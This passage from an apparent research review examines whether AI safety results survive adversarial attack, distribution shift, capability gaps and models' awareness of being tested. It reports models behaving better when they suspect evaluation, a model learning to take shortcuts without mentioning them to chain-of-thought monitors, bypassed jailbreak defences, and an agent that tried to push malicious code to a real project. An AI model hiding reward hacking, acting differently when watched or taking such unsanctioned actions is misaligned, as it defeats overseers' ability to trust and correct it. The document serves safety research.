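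AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility, without being asked, that it was in an alignment evaluation. Raising the possibility is weaker than believing it. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that raised the possibility in every conversation would score 100%. Showing that would require comparing the figure with how often the same model raises the possibility in real use.

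### Evidence for a large effect

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) studied refusals for the interpretability company Goodfire and AISI, in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. They sampled open-weight models on about 19 benchmarks and had another model flag reasoning that mentioned a possible test. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, about 3% to 6% of runs mentioned a possible test, and those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the others.

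The gap is large within the affected runs but has little effect on the overall score. Even if 6% of runs mention a test and refuse 18 points more often because of it, the benchmark's refusal rate rises by only about one point:

0.06 × 18 ≈ 1.1

The effect can be larger on prompts that invite suspicion. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) took the 55 prompts from one safety benchmark that had made Qwen3-32B most suspicious and ran each 500 times. They sorted the runs by what the model thought the user was testing.

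| What the model's reasoning mentions | Share of runs (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1 | 34.7 |
| A test of its capabilities | 10.4 | 42.6 |
| A test of its safety | 10.9 | 79.8 |
| Both | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| A test of some unspecified kind | 4.0 | 77.2 |

The model refused 44.7% of the time overall. If it had refused only as often when it suspected a test as when it didn't, it would have refused 34.7% of the time, so awareness of being tested could account for up to ten percentage points on these prompts. Some of that difference probably comes from the prompts themselves, because the model would often refuse requests that look like safety tests anyway. But even on the same prompts, Zhuang and Aranguri found that the model complied 57.3% of the time when it suspected a capability test and 25.2% when it suspected a safety test.

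The researchers also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning, and 10 of 11 shifted its answers in the predicted direction. However, the paper contradicts itself about which direction was predicted, so the comparison between natural runs is easier to rely on.

Refusals of this sort may not inflate safety scores, because a model that thinks "they might be testing my boundaries" may also refuse real users who test its limits. One reader made a similar point in the discussion of *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, arguing that a model suspecting a jailbreak is less concerning than one seeming well behaved in an alignment audit.

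Stronger evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add or subtract a direction in a model's activations as it runs. Anthropic identified features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become much more active during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. The 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing some of these features made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. Both changes brought its behaviour closer to that of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the new model's apparent improvement seems to have depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

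Anthropic found a more moderate effect in Claude Opus 4.6, according to its account quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one direction linked to awareness of being tested made the model misbehave more often than Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, though less often than Sonnet 4.5. This shows that the ranking of two models can depend on whether one of them suspects a test. Because Anthropic didn't steer the comparison models, the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is worse than Opus 4.5.

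Steering may change more than test awareness. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, random directions had much smaller effects, which suggests the result wasn't due to general disruption. But Zhuang and Aranguri cite work on a large open-weight model in which unrelated directions could have effects as large as those of directions meant to suppress awareness. They also cite Aranguri and Bloom's finding that directions for suppressing awareness overlap with directions for user intent. If steering makes a model represent the user's intent as more benign, it might increase compliance regardless of test awareness.

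### Anti-scheming training

The best-known alignment result affected by test awareness comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. In 2025 they trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Deceptive behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...*.

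The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They took covert actions less often when researchers edited the reasoning to add such statements, and more often when researchers removed them. The models therefore behaved better partly because they suspected a test.

Situational awareness didn't explain all of the thirtyfold fall in covert actions, but it is unclear how much it did explain. A model would improve on these tests whether it learned to follow the rules or to spot situations where someone might check them. The claim that training reduces covert actions probably holds in some form, but the reduction could be much smaller in real use. On the outcome scale, this result counts as weakened by situational awareness.

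The editing experiment could only address suspicion that the models put into words. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary of the study, this knowledge may make models score as safer even when their reasoning never mentions a test. If so, a developer could accidentally raise a model's safety scores by including papers about safety tests in its training data, and would find no sign of it in the model's reasoning.

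### Evidence for a small effect

Knecht and colleagues (May 2026) ran the broadest test of whether a model's stated awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. They used eight open-weight reasoning models and four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering harmful requests, scenarios where misaligned behaviour would be useful, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

In one experiment, researchers interrupted the model's reasoning about a third of the way through, inserted a sentence about being evaluated, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a reflective sentence unrelated to evaluation. In another experiment, they cut the reasoning off just before the model first mentioned a test, then resampled the rest until the model finished without mentioning one.

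They measured the change in the distribution of answers with Cohen's ω. If p₀ is the share of runs that give a certain answer in one condition and p₁ the share in the other, the usual formula is

ω = √( Σ (p₁ − p₀)² / p₀ )

with the sum taken over all possible answers. Suppose a model refuses half the time and complies half the time. If refusals rise to 53%, ω is 0.06, and if they rise to 56%, it is 0.12. By convention, 0.1 counts as a small effect.

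In results pooled across the models, inserting a sentence that mentioned the test changed the answers by at most 0.06 on any benchmark, and removing such sentences changed them by at most 0.12. Choices in the misalignment scenarios hardly changed under any condition. But when the researchers put the sentence at the very start of the reasoning, noncommittal answers to the political questions rose by 11.3 points (ω = 0.27). Knecht and colleagues suggest that models choose an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so the answer leads to the mention rather than the reverse.

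The study could detect only a limited effect on safety because the models rarely behaved badly on the safety and alignment benchmarks, so suspecting a test couldn't improve their behaviour much. The researchers also had difficulty removing the models' mentions of testing. Many models kept returning to the subject, often until the researchers reached their limit of 20 attempts, which suggests that the models still suspected a test after the mentions were removed.

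The other evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The agents made 122 attempts at two challenges, and AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI wasn't sure how far the model had recognized that it was dealing with real people.

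In October, AISI replayed the scenario to test whether the model had attacked because it thought the scenario was an exercise. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. If the model had been attacking because it believed nobody would get hurt, being told that the target was real should have made some difference.

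This evidence is weaker than it appears because the model may not have believed the statement "this person is real", which a tester could just as easily write into an invented scenario. The replay shows that a simple correction doesn't fix the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the person was real.

Nayan and colleagues found a related problem with telling models what situation they are in. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, sometimes with an added line about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests without the line, 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Either statement seems to make models more careful, perhaps just by drawing attention to the consequences. A study that had tested only the line about the grader would have reported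 a sizeable effect of test awareness where there may be almost none.

### Why the studies disagree

These studies measured different things, so many of their results are compatible. Knecht and colleagues changed what the models wrote about tests, while Anthropic's steering changed the internal activity behind that writing. If a model recognizes a test before it starts writing, deleting a sentence later won't undo that recognition.

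Models specially trained to behave differently in tests can do so even when their reasoning never mentions a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write Python code with more type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) when the setting looked like a test. They resampled the reasoning until no mention of testing remained. The main model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test settings, and a smaller model 65.3 points more often. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a short AISI project, found that similar models verbalised nearly all of their awareness unless told to answer without reasoning. The amount of unverbalised awareness may therefore vary a good deal, even among models trained to show the same behaviour.

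A model's mention of a test may also be weak evidence that it recognizes one. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* followed an open model through its training on 444 safety prompts. Mentions of testing were rare at the end of the initial training, in about 1.2% of the reasoning, and became common once the developers trained the model on example answers from another model. Of the examples for safety prompts, 21% mentioned a possible test, so Olmo may have learned "maybe they're testing me" partly as a stock phrase. Later reinforcement learning made the mentions about 1.5 times as frequent. Copying can't explain that increase in the same way, because the model was learning from its own attempts.

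Results also vary by model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most open-weight models on agentic misalignment scenarios, where an agent can harm its employer to protect itself or its goal. Results from such models are weak evidence about a model whose output raises the possibility of an alignment test 96% of the time. Averages across open models also hide large differences between them. Most of the safety effect in the study by Knecht and colleagues came from Qwen3-32B, the same model that Zhuang and Aranguri used for their main results.

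The same experiment can work on one open model and fail on another. Aranguri and Bloom found that, in Kimi K2.5, the sentence about the test was itself the cause of the change in compliance. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before such a sentence, the model expressed the same kind of suspicion again in 66% of continuations, usually within four sentences. Qwen's suspicion seems to come from the prompt and the earlier reasoning, so removing one sentence can't isolate its effect.

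The type of task should matter as well. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model has good reason to refuse even if it is sure the request is a test. In an agentic test, an action such as deleting a company's files does harm only if the situation is real. Awareness should therefore matter more in agentic tests, and most of the large effects do come from them. Examples include the anti-scheming study, the Sonnet 4.5 audit, and peralice's informal test, in which one added line sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating.

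But the pattern has exceptions. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, and Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from telling agents they were in an evaluation. The AISI replay was also agentic.

Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Donnelly and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who steered open-weight reasoning models towards or away from test awareness and found that the effect differed between models. On harmful tasks framed as real, making QwQ less aware lowered its compliance from 36.2% to 28.8%, but making Qwen3 less aware raised its compliance from 20.1% to 41.8%.

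An informal study, *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace*, found a similar split in newer models told they were in a safety review. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 34 points less often and Qwen3-235B refused 22 points more often, and neither mentioned being tested. Opus may have taken the review as a legitimate reason for the request. Averaging the two would show only a six-point drop in refusals and hide both shifts. Knecht and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own pooled results, where opposite shifts in different models partly cancelled out.

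### Probes that respond to formatting

Researchers could look for test awareness in a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. But benchmark questions tend to have numbered options and fixed answer formats, which real conversations lack. To separate test awareness from format, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared test and real prompts in both benchmark and casual formats. The linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the benchmark format and didn't generalize to free-form prompts, much as some lie probes had learned to track the prompt.

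The same applies when models are asked directly. On ordinary transcripts, the best open-weight model that Nayan and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, about chance. Some of what researchers have called awareness in smaller models is probably recognition of multiple-choice questions. If so, researchers who suppressed a direction that tracks formatting would see little change in safety and wrongly conclude that awareness is harmless.

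Probes and written reasoning also give different results for which prompts a model recognizes as tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The correlation between the probe's score for a prompt and how clearly the model's answer mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, a random direction had a higher correlation than the probe. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, so there was little for the probe to predict.

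Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a better standard for checking such tools. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in an evaluation, and to stop writing about evaluations in its reasoning. The sign served as a label for each answer. Ten linear probes and two newer kinds of interpretability tool all failed to predict the sign reliably from the model's activations.

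The trained model also responded differently to different kinds of tests. It added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 2.6% of its answers to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. When a prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the StrongREJECT figure rose to 93.9%. For a model like this one, recognizing exams would not distort the results of a refusal test.

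### Uninterpretable and overturned results

Apollo Research received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 to test before release, as *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes, but declined to give an assessment of the model's alignment. Heidari and colleagues, who do not name the evaluator, explain that the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

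AISI, by contrast, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted only 2.3% of the time. Both findings can be right, because the two organizations used different tests and possibly different versions of the model. The rate at which a model mentions tests depends on both the model and the test, so developers can't quote it as a fixed property of the model.

Nobody showed that Opus 4.6 behaves worse in real use than it did in Apollo's tests. To overturn a safety result, someone has to find a difference in behaviour, such as a model cheating more once it stops suspecting a test. A result is uninterpretable if a safe model and an unsafe one would both be likely to produce it.

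How quickly that happens depends on how many tests the model recognizes. In an invented example, a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of the tests that it takes for real use and never in those it recognizes. Testers run 100 tests and see no misbehaviour. The chance of such a clean record is 0.9 to the power of the number of unrecognized tests:

| Tests the model recognizes | Chance that a misaligned model passes all 100 |
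|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 90 | 35% |
| 96 | 66% |

If the model recognizes 50 of the tests, a clean record is still strong evidence against this kind of misalignment, but if it recognizes 96, the record is hardly evidence at all. The example assumes the worst about how the model acts on its suspicion, and the research on open-weight models suggests that many models barely act on it. But testers can't assume the same of a new model, since its intentions are what they are trying to find out.

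Anthropic could go further than Apollo because it had access to the model's internals. Its steering experiment gave at least a rough estimate of how much worse Opus 4.6 behaves when it is less aware of being tested. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no such access. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers has fewer ways to find out whether a model that passes a test would behave as well if it didn't recognize the test.

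A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model sabotages its task while suspecting a test, it has still committed sabotage, and a developer should want to know why the suspicion didn't prevent it. The rate of misbehaviour may not carry over to real use, because the model might have treated the situation as a game. But when a model suspects a test and behaves well, we can't tell from the transcript whether it had good intentions or was just being cautious.

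An uninterpretable result belongs under "untested" on the outcome scale, because nobody has compared the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion that it is being tested. Counting it as overturned would exaggerate how often this assumption overturns published findings, and counting it as survived would be worse. The anti-scheming result and the Sonnet 4.5 audit count as weakened, since behaviour got worse in both when researchers reduced the model's awareness of being tested. Most of the refusal and alignment scores in the study by Knecht and colleagues survived, but only with respect to awareness that the model stated.

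Changes between versions of a model are especially hard to interpret. In AISI's replay of its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said they were being tested. They may have become safer, more suspicious of tests, or both.

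## How the four assumptions compare across the cases

The table below checks one main result from each of the seven groups of studies against the four assumptions, and gives the outcome of the re-test and one number. "Untested" means only that none of the studies discussed so far restored the assumption for that result. A wider search would probably fill some of these gaps. For example, Cundy and Gleave, who built the DolusChat lie probe, titled their 2025 paper *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, so training a model against a lie detector apparently sometimes defeats the detector.

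| Published result | Adversarial optimization | Distribution shift | Capability gap | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences stop jailbreaks and prompt injections | Overturned (12 of 12 bypassed) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge | Overturned (8 of 8 methods lost ground) | Narrowed (1 of 2 methods held) | Untested | Untested |
| Probes detect lies | Untested | Narrowed (AUROC fell to 0.44) | Untested | Untested |
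| A linear probe detects requests for cyberattacks | Weakened (48% missed) | Overturned (99% missed) | Untested | Untested |
| Debate helps a weaker judge | Narrowed (2-point gain) | Untested | Narrowed (3 of 5 pairings gained) | Untested |
| Strong models outperform their weak supervisors | Untested | Narrowed (worse on 11 of 19 corruptions) | Untested | Untested |
| Safety tests show how a model behaves in use | Untested | Narrowed (6 of 6 models differed) | Untested | Weakened (2 of 3 results) |

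Only 11 of the 28 cells have an outcome, and no row is complete. None of the 11 outcomes is "survived", partly because the claims in the first column are broad and a single exception can narrow them. Some individual methods did survive, such as the unlearning method RMU after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

Two cells may look wrong. Weak-to-strong training is marked "untested" for the capability gap even though the students were far more capable than their supervisors. The original experiment already included that gap, so there was nothing to restore. In the last row, the six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in safety tests than in production, so the tests were too pessimistic but still did not accurately reflect how the models behaved in use.

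### Counting methods or counting cases

The next table counts a result as damaged if the re-test overturned, weakened or narrowed it.

| Assumption | Methods damaged | Cases damaged | Cases overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial optimization | 33 of 34 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Distribution shift | 12 of 25 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Capability gap | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

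The 34 methods tested under adversarial optimization are 12 defences, 8 unlearning methods, 13 misuse-probe designs, and debate. The 25 tested under distribution shift are 2 unlearning methods, 8 lie probes, the same 13 misuse-probe designs, weak-to-strong training, and behavioural testing. The three for situational awareness are results rather than methods: the anti-scheming training, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the benchmark scores in the study by Knecht and colleagues.

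Each assumption damaged every case it was tried on, so counting damaged cases doesn't separate them. Counting methods puts adversarial optimization far ahead of distribution shift, at 97% against 48%. But the 48% figure depends heavily on which shift is counted. For the misuse probes it uses long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues also tested the same 13 designs on several other kinds of input. For each kind, the table shows how many designs missed a larger share of those inputs than of short attacks.

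| Input | Designs that did worse than on short attacks |
|---|---|
| Long prompts | 2 of 13 |
| Known jailbreaks | 3 of 13 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 11 of 13 |
| Red-team prompts (adversarial) | 12 of 13 |

If multi-turn attacks represent distribution shift instead of long prompts, its total rises from 12 to 21 of 25, much closer to the adversarial figure. The one design that did better on red-team prompts than on short attacks also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it isn't a success either.

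The lie probes present a similar problem. Seven of the eight published probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Llama had an AUROC below 0.85 when both answers followed the persona prompt, but only three scored below chance. Counting only those three would lower the total for distribution shift to 8 of 25. A stricter rule would also lower the adversarial total somewhat. For instance, the unlearning method TAR only went from 28% to 36% after tampering, and one linear probe missed 14% of red-team prompts compared with 11% of short attacks.

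The methods aren't independent. All 13 misuse probes read the same model and were tested on the same prompts. Circuit breaking also appears twice in the adversarial total, once as a jailbreak defence and once as an unlearning method called representation rerouting. Nasr and colleagues got past the jailbreak defence in every attempt on a standard set of harmful requests, and tampering restored most of the biology knowledge that the unlearning method was supposed to suppress.

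### What the cases support

From the earlier cases, one might expect adversarial optimization to overturn most results, distribution shift to overturn mainly interpretability results, capability gaps to have conditional effects, and situational awareness to have mixed ones.

The evidence for the first assumption is good. Adversarial optimization damaged nearly every method, in forms including rewritten prompts, further training of the model's weights, and a solver trained to win its judge's approval. Nasr and colleagues point to the same pattern outside these seven cases, such as in defences against poisoned training data and defences meant to hide whether someone's data was used in training.

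The failures have also been hard to fix. Better probe designs cut the share of long prompts they missed from 99% to 3%, but they still missed many red-team prompts. Limiting the length of critiques made debate training work for longer, but the critic found other ways to exploit a weaker judge.

Distribution shift needs no adversary, since nobody chose the personas, long prompts or corrupted photographs to defeat a method. It is less clear that shift mainly breaks interpretability results. Only two of the five damaged cases involve interpretability, although they include the largest drops, and the others include unlearning and weak-to-strong training. Shift may be better described as breaking methods that learned a pattern from a narrow set of examples, such as probes or a student that learns from a supervisor labelling unfamiliar pictures.

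Shift has been easier to repair when researchers could identify what had changed. The repaired lie probe scored 0.976 on the persona test that earlier probes had failed. When researchers couldn't isolate one cause, as with multi-turn attacks, repairs have helped less.

The effects of capability gaps seem to depend on conditions and sometimes change direction. Debate helped only some weaker judges. It beat collaboration only for the stronger judges that Jiang and colleagues tested, probably because those judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

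Groups of judges are another example. Carro and colleagues had several people judge each debate and combined their answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the group procedures significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges. When the AI judges on a panel were all alike and discussed their answers, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. On mixed panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a wrong answer. A repair that works for human overseers may therefore not help AI ones.

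The evidence on situational awareness is limited and mixed. Two results got worse when researchers reduced the model's awareness of being tested, but a large set of benchmark scores hardly changed. Since the researchers changed awareness in different ways, the different outcomes may be due to their methods as much as the models.

### How selection inflates a break rate

People who re-test a published method often do so because they suspect it is weak. Successful attacks are also easier to publish than failed ones. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most an evaluation of a defence can do is fail to prove that the defence is broken. A failed attack is therefore inconclusive, and researchers may not write it up.

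In an invented example, a field has published 100 methods, of which 40 would fail a good re-test and 60 would pass. Researchers can partly guess which ones are fragile, so they re-test 30% of the fragile methods and 10% of the sound ones. They break 12 methods and fail to break 6, then publish all 12 successes but only 2 of the failures.

| Stage | Fragile | Sound | Apparent break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
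| All published methods | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Re-tested | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| Re-test published | 12 | 2 | 86% |

A reader of the literature would conclude that 86% of methods break, when the true figure is 40%. Each kind of selection multiplies the odds of a break by three:

(40 / 60) × 3 × 3 = 6, and 6 / (6 + 1) ≈ 86%

We can reverse the same calculation and apply it to the real counts. Adversarial attacks damaged 33 methods and left one intact, which gives odds of 33 to 1. Dividing the odds by nine leaves about 3.7 to 1, a break rate of 79%. Distribution shift damaged 12 methods and left 13 intact, so the same correction would lower its break rate from 48% to 9%. Selection this strong could explain most of the damage from shift but not most of the damage from attacks.

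These corrected figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows how strong the selection was and the adversarial estimate depends on one survivor, the probe that flagged most harmless security conversations. Selection may also work in the other direction, since researchers like to re-test well-known methods, which may be better than average, and the four audits of defences left out some of the designs most likely to survive.

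Some direct evidence indicates that unpublished failures are not the main reason for the high adversarial count. Tramèr and colleagues fixed their list of 13 image defences in advance, reported on every one, and broke them all. This kept them from hiding failures, although they could still have picked weak targets. No comparable evidence exists for situational awareness or capability gaps.

### Other reasons the columns aren't comparable

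Even without selection, adversarial optimization would have an advantage in a count like this, because it looks for the worst case. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define the robustness of a model f at an input x by

δ(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over every allowed change from x to x′

where d measures how different the two outputs are. An attack that works gives a lower bound on δ, since the worst case must be at least that bad. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof, and proofs of this kind are very hard to scale to large language models. Attackers can therefore show that a method fails, but nobody can show by attacking it that it holds.

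Results under distribution shift are usually averages, so a probe that misses 3% of attacks hidden in long prompts has done well. But an attacker who can find out which 3% it misses has a working attack. The same probe would therefore pass in the distribution-shift column and fail in the attacker column.

Researchers also have better tools for testing some assumptions than others. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later tests showed that most of the informal defences for image classifiers were flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Anyone who wanted to re-test an image defence could start with those attacks.

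Attacks on language models are less mature, which suggests that the adversarial count may be too low for them. Schwinn and colleagues noted in early 2025 that people still outperformed automated attacks, and people also outperformed the automated search in the contest Nasr and colleagues ran later that year. Schwinn and colleagues also described a check that worked for images but not for text. An attacker allowed to change an image without limit can replace it with a different image, so a defence that survives this must be interfering with the test. Even unlimited attacks on language models often failed without a lot of manual effort, so surviving one was weak evidence of robustness.

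There is no standard procedure for restoring the situational awareness assumption. Researchers edit the model's reasoning, steer its activations or add a line to the prompt, and these methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. The small number of damaged results in that column is a poor guide to how many would break if restoring the assumption were as routine as running an attack.

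The capability gap has a more basic difficulty because researchers can only score a judge or a student on questions with known answers. Its column therefore covers only the milder versions of the problem.

### Failures that no dropped assumption explains

Some published results fail even when no one restores any of the four assumptions. Results on sparse autoencoders are a prominent example. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned list. Many features appear to stand for a recognizable concept, such as a place or a programming language. Researchers hoped these features would make it easier to detect and control what a model is doing.

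In 2025, several teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification datasets, some on the autoencoder's features and others on the raw activations. They chose conditions where the features should have helped, such as few training examples or some wrong labels. The feature-based probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. The features also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and bad data, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods.

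Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. Distribution shift widened the gap, but the features had no clear advantage even on data like the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

The earlier work on autoencoders lacked a good baseline, rather than an attack, a wider capability gap or a model that had been told about a test. It had shown that the features were interpretable, and often that they could be used for something, but it had less often tested whether a method that needed fewer resources worked as well. One of the baselines, the attention probe, has since been more useful than the features, at least for monitoring. Kramár and colleagues credit Kantamneni and colleagues with introducing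 it, and it became the starting point for several of Google's misuse probes.

Later work has defended a narrower use, as in Peng, Movva and colleagues' *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). The comparisons above all began with a known concept and labelled examples of it, which is where an ordinary probe works best. But a researcher who doesn't know what to look for can't train a probe. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic looked for whichever features had become more active during alignment training. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) also report that features steer a model much better if researchers select them by their effect on its output.

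The claim that these features help with practical tasks therefore counts as narrowed. The four columns don't cover it or some of the other errors in the seven cases. Multiple-choice scores did not distinguish a model that had lost some biology knowledge from one that could barely write. One lie probe's catch rate depended on how its developers' code set a threshold. Fan and colleagues found that a model treated with the unlearning method ELM still gave correct free-form answers to 38% of the hazardous questions, compared with 70% for the original model, before anyone tried to recover the knowledge. A full account of why alignment results fail would need at least one more column, for bad measurement.

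### Optimization without an attacker

In most of the adversarial re-tests, someone tried to break a method. But training can also find a method's weaknesses, even when the developers did not intend it to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

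Many developers monitor a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task properly. This monitoring is at risk if training also penalizes the model for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, because the model can avoid the penalty by either not taking shortcuts or not mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, measured by how often related terms appeared in the model's reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

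Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number rose in line with the signs in its solutions. The figures then work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The number of shortcuts disclosed in the model's output fell only slightly, so the 61% drop in related terms greatly exaggerates even that decline. A developer who tracked only those terms would have thought the training was working.

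Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Both the accident and the comparison are limited as evidence, though, because the affected run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards instead of designing it as an experiment.

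This is adversarial optimization as defined at the start, because the training process selected for behaviour that got past a check. The adversarial column therefore also applies to developers with no hostile users, since a model can learn to get around any check that influences its training. The debate experiments had the same problem when the solver learned to impersonate its judge. In both cases the researchers could see what was happening, because Google could inspect the solutions and the debate team knew the right answers. On harder tasks, a developer may have only the model's reasoning to go on.

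### Are all four just distribution shift?

The four columns arguably describe a single problem, in which a method works on one set of inputs and fails on another. An attack produces unusual inputs, a more capable model produces unfamiliar outputs, and a model that recognizes tests behaves differently in use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* similarly describes awareness as a reason test results may not carry over to the real world.

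The unlearning study by Fan and colleagues partly supports the view that relearning and unrelated fine-tuning are versions of the same problem, since most of the added training meant to make forgetting last helped against both. But the distinction is still useful, because NPO and RMU ranked differently under the two tests. Fan and colleagues compare this with the difference between robustness to attacks and robustness to unfamiliar data, and recommend testing both.

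The remedies differ too. The paper on external validity lists three: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Only the first would help with an ordinary shift. A photograph classifier does badly on blurred pictures whether or not its training data describes blur tests. A repair for an ordinary shift also tends to last, because long prompts don't change in response to a better probe, whereas attackers and models still in training do.

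The term "distribution shift" therefore accurately describes what went wrong in every case, but it leaves out the cause, which determines what a repair has to withstand.

### Will awareness and capability gaps matter more later?

The counts come from re-tests of models from the past few years, and the less tested assumptions may matter more as models improve. According to the paper on external validity, researchers have already seen leading models detect tests and behave differently as a result. The paper argues that without countermeasures, this compromises the conclusions people draw from evaluations.

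Capability gaps should also widen. Elasky and colleagues describe a study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate and a game about finding backdoors in code. Success rates fell in all four as the overseen model got stronger, though debate did best at a given gap between overseer and model.

Developers may also notice such changes late. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could presumably hide a shortcut more easily.

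Greater capability affects more than these two columns. A more capable model is also better at attacking and at learning whatever its training accidentally rewards. In the debate experiments, the critic's bluffing got worse when the researchers weakened the judge, so a wider capability gap made the optimization more damaging. It may become harder to tell which assumption overturned a result, because a strong model under training pressure could exploit a weak overseer and recognize its tests at the same time.

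Some evidence points the other way. Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models, at least for lies about trivia that the researchers could check.

The prediction that awareness and capability gaps will matter most is plausible, and the low counts in their columns are hardly evidence against it, since each column has only one filled cell. The counts do show that adversarial optimization is already a serious problem for methods in use, including some that no outsider has attacked.

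## Which checks authors should run first

Authors may do better to start with a check that takes an afternoon, even if it breaks fewer results than an adversarial attack would. Attacks damaged nearly every method that researchers tried them on, which is a reason to choose one when there is time for only one check, but a good attack can take weeks to build.

### Failure probability divided by cost

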